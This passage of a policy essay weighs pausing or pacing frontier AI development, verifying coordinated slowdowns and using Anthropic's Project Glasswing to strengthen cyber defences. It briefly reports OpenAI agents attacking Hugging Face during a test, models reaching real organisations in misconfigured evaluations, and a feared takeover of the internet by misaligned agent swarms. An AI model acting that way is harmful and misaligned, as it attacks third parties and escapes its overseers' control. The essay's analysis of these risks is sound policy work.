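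A developer can also tie its rule to an event that nobody needs to interpret. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Everyone at the company can tell whether 14 days have passed, but the wait is the same length for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

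Outside judges are another possible answer. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good safety argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Those third parties need to see the evidence, and the public can check their decisions only if they are allowed to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

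### The cost of acting alone

Anthropic ended its unconditional promise on the grounds that a developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals. This is a serious concern, but it applies much more strongly to pauses than to thresholds in general. With a margin of 13 months, the developer in the example can keep improving its models while it builds the safeguard. It has to spend resources on the safeguard earlier than its rivals do, but it doesn't have to pause for six months. Part of the disadvantage of acting alone therefore comes from setting the trigger too high. This argument is weaker when nobody knows how to build the safeguard, since no margin is then certain to be long enough.

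A leading developer can accept a delay of weeks even without a margin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A safeguard that took six months to build could therefore erase a leading developer's whole lead.

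A conditional promise reduces the exposure further, since no developer has to go first. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' protections, but only if it has strong evidence about all of them, and it expects that it will often lack that information. One secretive or careless developer is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

The remaining option is to impose the threshold on everyone. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei, in the same November essay, called for the government to slow AI development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improved to match. Such a rule would keep a careful American company from losing ground to a careless American rival, though it could still lose ground to a Chinese one unless China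 adopted a similar rule.

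## The case for slowing the leading developers together

Suppose a jump leaves frontier models six months ahead of the safeguards they need. A developer that pauses alone to build them could lose its lead without making its rivals' models any safer. If all the leading developers pause for the same six months, the safeguards can catch up with every frontier model and nobody loses their place. People who favour a joint slowdown therefore look for a way to hold rivals to the same pause.

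Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early version of a joint slowdown in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the other developers, who pause similar work. They resume once they have studied the capability and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everybody's models, or law. It is an if-then commitment that one company's discovery triggers for all the companies. This would be especially useful after a threshold effect, when rivals are probably close to the same capability and may not have noticed.

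### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the think-tank researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest how governments could use such an option. Governments would first specify the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Past that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they think it will be impossible unless governments prepare for it now.

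Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that capabilities should grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He gave two reasons, neither of which depends on a sudden jump in capability. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

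Dario Amodei said he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend the time on alignment, testing, running the companies more carefully, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

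Amodei wanted every frontier company to admit independent evaluators. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify them. But Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. It named no model that it would delay, so readers could not tell what it would give up by pacing. The six-week delay it announced on 30 November partly answers this complaint, although Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

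*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announces a delay and lists five principles for a federal law on frontier companies. Diario TI gives the details.

- Risk assessment. A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
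- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Pacing. An agency would set the capability thresholds for blocking training or deployment. Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power and suggests no values.

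Unless the agency intervened, the speed limit would expire on a known date even if nobody had made the model safer, whereas a threshold would hold until the company showed that its safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic's own trial of the speed limit sets a wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would add twelve weeks. The wait that Amodei proposes for the law would add a year to a year and a half over the same six generations, about as much time as he says safety researchers need.

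A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a different kind of limit, on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first safeguard would be monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. The thresholds would be defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

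Under Amodei's rule, a developer that can make a stronger model safe may build it. Altman and Brockman would sometimes hold the model back even then, because they think people might be unable to control a perfectly aligned system that is vastly beyond their understanding. They do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

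It is hard to tell from such statements whether a company would slow down if others did. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* cites a report that Altman told employees OpenAI was open to slowing but that he worried competitors would not coordinate. A company in a trust dilemma would say that, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which also prefers a joint slowdown to a race but would break its promise if it could. An agreement therefore needs somebody who can check that companies are keeping their promises.

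### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and outsiders know even less. Amodei proposes embedding a team of evaluators from an independent organisation, such as METR, inside a company, with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Banking regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks in the same way.

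The difference from ordinary testing is clearest with a waiting period. A tester who receives a finished model can learn what it can do, but can't tell whether the company used it for research on the third day of the wait. Someone who can read the company's internal records and talk to its staff has a reasonable chance of finding out.

Altman promised on the day of the September essay that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz praises both commitments in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but observes that the companies have not given evaluators an employee's full access because they have trade secrets to protect. Even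 partial access has been useful. METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own research threshold, so the reviewers did more than repeat what Anthropic told them. But they cannot stop a company from doing anything, and if it breaks its promise and doesn't mind the publicity, only a regulator or a court can make it comply.

### The response window

Rival governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors work inside their laboratories, so they would take longer to discover cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how quickly they would need to discover it. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving capabilities but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower overtakes it, so the time it has to notice is the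 follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The catch-up time is longer than six months. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

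where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the progress from copying divided by the progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. When *u* is 3.9, copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress and the catch-up time is twice the original lead, or 12 months. Gan works backwards here. He takes the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and infers how much copying would explain them.

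The window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Both keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and runs faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but that research capacity doubles only every year because of diminishing returns. The catch-up time then falls from 12 months for a programme started at the beginning of the pause to 8.6 months for one started a year later. Inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating would be too slow to catch the later programme in time.

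They can work faster, but this costs more, and Gan asks when the cost becomes too high. He scores the outcomes for each country from its chance of surviving, its share of control over the future, and its costs. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an undetected secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the rival discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts and both are back in the race. When the probability of timely discovery is *q*, cheating does not pay if

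1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least about 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. With Gan's price for monitoring, and with a leader that can restart instantly, the costs work out as follows.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from restraint |
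|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A verified promise by both countries to do equal safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

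Gan does not offer these dates as forecasts. He writes that there is no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control, and he assumes that the leader could not cheat its way to a decisive advantage in under 12 months. The result also depends on whether the follower can use a temporary lead to decisive effect. In his model, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first.

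Deterrence in the model is also fairly weak. The chance of timely discovery is 32 percent, so 68 percent of secret advances would succeed, and the agreement holds only because governments correctly calculate that cheating isn't worth it. By Gan's formula, monitoring good enough to let only one in ten succeed would cost about 5.2 even at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country gains.

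The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it requires only that chips keep accumulating and that more chips speed up research. It counts against Amodei's preference for capability thresholds over caps on computing power. Companies waiting at a threshold can keep building data centres, so whoever breaks the agreement later will move faster. The finding also poses a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The two countries would need either much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes or a limit on new chips.

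When rivals are more alike, there is less time to detect a violation. In Gan's analysis, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in his baseline. Gan is writing about countries, but the leading American companies look more like this pair than like his baseline, so an agreement among them probably needs evaluators who can detect a violation within weeks.

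### If China does not join

The September proposal had a poor political reception. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about regulation now but argues that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

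Amodei argues that protecting its lead would let the United States proceed more cautiously. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists the measures he wants. The government would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres. Companies would guard their weights and research secrets better, and make it harder for others to train on their models' outputs. These measures would slow both the follower's own research and its copying, so they should lengthen the response window. But the Global Times objects to these same measures, and they may make China less willing to sign any agreement.

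Gan's model gives this answer some support. In his grim scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length reduces it only slightly further, to 27 percent. The leader could also slow down without stopping. Even if it cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute, the full-speed share, to just under 1 percent, the follower would never overtake it. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower's own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. If China's laboratories are better than that, the leader has less room to slow down.

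The model's low probabilities of catastrophe assume that the danger ends everywhere when one country completes its AI safely, for example because it can then defend the world. If the other country must also complete its development, the chance of catastrophe with a joint 24-month pause is 79 percent instead of 7. And if the follower races, some domestic rules increase the total danger even though they make the leader's own work safer. One of them is a lag on the models that developers may use for research, which resembles Amodei's waiting period. It slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. An American speed limit could therefore do harm unless the United States also slowed the follower or reached an agreement with it.

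### Whether the leaders would profit

Critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown want protection from competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply, and that the rules would stifle new ones. But in a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic had proposed to exempt most newcomers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover a developer only if it used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

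Even with the exemption, the leaders could be suspected of protecting themselves from one another. Competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises laboratories on how to reduce the legal risk. The leaders would also save money by slowing down. In Gan's example, 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from restraint is money it does not spend on development. Such savings make an agreement easier to keep, but they would also appeal to companies that cared nothing about safety. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A limit that a regulator sets in public, after hearing from customers and smaller rivals, is less open to abuse than one the leaders negotiate in private.

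### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that developers can build it safely. Häggström thinks developers should stop completely, and compared the September proposal to braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei could not then object that authoritarian states would get ahead, and would have to rely on the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief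 in the essay.

Pausing training would not remove the danger from models that already exist. OpenAI was testing a model it had already trained when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a ban on new training runs would not have prevented the attack. Gan represents this danger with a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per month given that none has happened yet. If the rate stays at 1 percent a month, the risk over a year-long pause is about 11 percent. Safety research during the pause can lower the rate. At the speed Gan assumes, a year of research cuts the monthly rate by nearly two thirds, and the risk over the year falls to about 7 percent. Developers can do much of that research without pausing, and a pause mainly gives them time to finish it before they have to deal with a stronger model.

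## The case for continuing development and strengthening defences

Some people share Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, and think this risk rules out any slowdown. Others want development to continue because they expect any dangerous capability to become widely available soon after it first appears. They would rather spend the time in between on strengthening defences than on trying to stop the spread. People can hold this second view without caring who is ahead, and vice versa.

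### Keeping the lead

Vice President JD Vance put the argument for keeping the lead bluntly in a New York Times interview in May 2025. He asked whether China would pause too if the United States did, or whether Americans would end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins comes from the same fear.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was only nanoseconds behind America, which had to win by racing ahead and attracting the world's developers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that closing American models would not stop adversaries from stealing them and would make America more likely not to lead at all. Both men had a commercial stake, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and Meta was then giving its models away. They disagree with Amodei, who would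 keep the lead through export controls and tighter secrecy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead improves safety because it lets the leader choose when to slow down. He expected AI to automate AI research and compress years of progress into perhaps one year, which he thought would be the most dangerous period. A country only two months ahead of its rival could not stop to fix problems during that year without risking its lead. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead.

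The argument therefore depends on how long the lead is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anybody can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind.

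Leads of that size might allow a pause of weeks, or a few months at most. But they are averages over many skills, and a leader can be further ahead in one of them. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep cyberattacks from start to finish. That shows a lead in cybersecurity, but not how many months ahead the model was.

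Aschenbrenner's argument also conflicts with Vance's. If slowing down always lets China make the next jump first, the leader can never use its lead for safety. If the leader can safely use some of it, a slowdown at home is sometimes reasonable. A lead over China also belongs to the country rather than to one company. If Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks while an equally advanced American developer carries on, the United States stays just as far ahead. The danger from China is therefore a much weaker reason against a delay by a single company than against slowing the whole American industry.

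### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that the first developer to reach a capability pays a lot for it, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it. A government that tried to stop this spread would have to control more and more people, eventually including anyone with an ordinary computer. She proposes treating the first appearance as a warning and using the buffer to prepare.

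*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, describes how society could prepare by adapting, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Measures can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For example, the threat of prosecution might deter a cyberattack on a hospital, patched software might block it, and good backups would let the hospital recover.

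Defenders can use only part of the buffer, because they can't start until they know about the capability. Suppose a developer first has it in January, tells outsiders in March, and anyone can download a model with the same ability in October. The two-month deployment lag leaves defenders seven of the buffer's nine months. A defence that takes five months is ready in August, but one that takes a year leaves people exposed from October to the following March. The buffer might last a year after a breakthrough that rivals struggle to repeat, but only weeks after a threshold effect.

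A leading developer could accept Toner's argument and still stop after each new capability to let defenders catch up before starting on the next. The reason to continue is that the newest model may also be the best tool for defence.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in cybersecurity. It argues that refusals, filters and access controls fail once attackers can run and retrain a model on their own machines. Attackers also don't need a very good model. For illustration, if an attempt cost $1 and a success brought in $10,000, an attacker who succeeded once in 5,000 attempts would double their money. Attacks on small or obscure targets used to be too expensive because of the human labour involved, and AI agents remove much of that cost.

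The paper's remedy is for defenders to build agents that can attack, confine them to audited test environments, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. This requires further development and creates new dangerous models that somebody could steal.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use an adaptation buffer in this way in 2026. In March, the press found a draft announcement that the company had accidentally made public. According to Fortune (2026), the draft described the Mythos model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, and warned that a wave of such models would soon exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

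On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would give it to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also argued that the model's abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not part of the project, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

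Anthropic then widened access in stages.

- On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted.
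- In August it let business customers scan their own code with a later model, Mythos 5, and set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.
- On 6 October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. The first is for defensive work, the second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and the third is for the few that test things like power grids and flight systems.

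Anthropic used simulated cyberattacks to test whether these levels differ in practice, and published the results. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that safeguards blocked the publicly available model on the first prompt every time. At the defensive level, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. At the second level, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without safeguards. The second level therefore depends on how well Anthropic vets its users.

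### What the defenders found and fixed

The model was good at finding flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

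The count later grew to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This figure comes from a survey of partners in which only 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. They and Anthropic had released over 9,300 patches. That is about 7 percent of the flaws, but the real share is probably higher because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many they had patched.

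Anthropic's scans of open-source software show more clearly what happens after vulnerabilities are found. The May column combines the company's first update with figures from its public dashboard, as copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November column comes from the latest version of the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
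|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Some of these may not be real flaws, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check. Anthropic also probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. On the other hand, the dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and users may take much longer to install it.

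A shortage of people slows nearly every stage. Outside security firms have to reproduce each candidate flaw, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write and test the fix. Several told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly. Companies repairing their own code used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. TNW (2026) criticised Anthropic's August fund on the grounds that free use of a model helps only projects that already have people to run it.

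### What the critics said

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's Glasswing project since April and suspects that it was largely marketing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. VulnCheck also says that maintainers had fixed just 217 of Anthropic's findings, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that figure.

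The figure of 217 is too low. It counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard shows 629 patches on the same date. Neither number includes the partners' work on their own private code, where most of the reported flaws were. Still, 629 out of 5,087 is a low share, about 12%.

The low rate of exploitation is harder to interpret. Garrity takes it as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the rate would also be low if defenders found flaws first and fixed them quietly. Todd cites VulnCheck's own finding that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered by AI in the first half of 2026, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers need only a few useful flaws and ignore most of the rest, however they were discovered.

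VulnCheck's best evidence concerns the quality of reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and that the other six were minor. Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2 percent of reviewed findings as valid. The two figures measure different things, because the scanning service sends its findings to maintainers without human review, and Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no need to fix it. One project can't establish the general error rate, but for curl's maintainers the service mostly produced extra work. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that curl was already getting security reports at twice the previous year's rate.

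### How long the head start lasted

The technology site TNW reported that OpenAI was offering its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted security teams at around the time of Anthropic's May update. If the two companies' models were comparable, Anthropic's head start over other developers lasted less than two months.

Defenders keep their head start until attackers can use a similar model without safeguards, so a second careful developer does not put them at a disadvantage. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards. That would give defenders a head start of 8 to 14 months from the April announcement.

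By November there were signs that the time was running out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Anthropic says other models increasingly find the same flaws, so it can no longer expect one to stay private for months. Duplicates in its ledger also rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck believes other people had found and fixed many of those flaws first. Part of the rise may come from bookkeeping, since Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had not updated the ledger from May until the start of September.

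The disclosure deadline is in effect an adaptation buffer for a single flaw. A longer deadline gives the maintainer more time, but it also gives attackers more time to find the flaw independently while users don't know they need to protect themselves. When the deadline passes, Anthropic publishes the details whether or not a patch exists, and attackers can read them too. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This doesn't show that 30 days is enough, because the average excludes flaws that are still unpatched, and some of those have already passed the 90-day deadline. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

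### Where defence helps less

Glasswing started with the most important software, which was sensible given its limited number of partners. Zhuo and colleagues expect automated attackers to target neglected systems that attackers used to ignore, and many of these have no maintainer to receive a report. The October programme accepts regional hospitals and small utilities, but a hospital still has to apply, scan its systems and install the fixes. Measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as a second login check and good records of network activity, may help these organisations more.

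Software is also a fairly favourable case for adaptation. The model that finds a flaw can often help write the patch, and a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy. A model that helped someone design a pathogen might also help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. A buffer of 8 to 14 months might not be long enough for that.

Defence helps least when the danger is the developer's own system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody had to copy or steal those models first, so defenders had no chance to prepare while the models spread. Well-patched software would still make such an attack harder, but if only the developer has the attacking model, its targets cannot have used it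 to find their own flaws beforehand.

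## Do AI capabilities jump?

How much to prepare for a jump depends on how often jumps happen and how large they are. The history of other technologies gives a rough base rate. AI's record is much shorter, and it shows a clear acceleration in 2024 but no jump in general ability of more than about two years' worth of progress. Jumps on individual tests have been far larger.

### Jumps in other technologies

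AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. It found usable data for 38 trends in 21 areas, such as bridge lengths and the speed of Atlantic crossings, and worked out how many years early each new record had arrived. AI Impacts reports these totals:

| Trends with at least one | Out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Jump of ten years or more | 20 |
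| Jump of a hundred years or more | 15 |
| Jump of a hundred years or more that clearly broke with the earlier trend | 12 |

The last row is the most reliable, because when records are patchy, whether a jump appears can depend on how one draws the earlier trend. Ten events account for the jumps in that row, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

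Twelve out of 38 is nearly a third, but AI Impacts picked trends that it expected to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. The trends also cover long periods. On average, each had about one clear hundred-year jump per thousand years.

Of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the height of a building, 11 had a hundred-year jump, compared with none of the six that came closer to tracking how well a product served its purpose. The *Great Eastern* was a huge jump in ship size, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Most AI tests are closer to measuring a feature than a purpose, so test scores will probably jump more often than usefulness does.

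The only other AI trend in the survey besides chess programs is image recognition, which didn't have a jump of even ten years either. The 2012 program AlexNet is famous as a breakthrough in image recognition, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

Some historical jumps were threshold effects. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes became faster for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Once planes had the range, the record reflected all their earlier gains in speed at once.

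AI Impacts has not found a convincing argument that AGI is more likely than other technologies to involve a large jump, though it considers the question open. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and these inventions have rarely caused jumps.

Another argument is that steady technical progress can produce a sudden payoff, as when a slightly better boat is the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers that if crossing a threshold is worth a lot, people will spend a lot to cross it early. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed. Manufacturers would build such a gun as soon as they could do it for just under a hundred times the usual cost, and the high price would cancel most of the benefit to their customers.

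This reply is more convincing about profits than about dangers, because a weapon's cost doesn't change how much harm it does. A developer may also cross a dangerous threshold by accident while improving something else, without spending anything to cross it early.

AI Impacts formed its view when it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Its finished survey found 15 events that clearly caused a jump of that size. Jumps therefore look somewhat less rare, but most of the technologies in the survey still had no jump that was clearly equal to a century of progress.

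### The first reasoning models

Individual AI tests are poor for measuring long trends because models typically reach the top scores within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes. Its Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and counts 264 models. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty from the results of models that took several tests, and it treats a good score on a hard test as stronger evidence of a model's general ability (see Epoch AI's *FAQ*).

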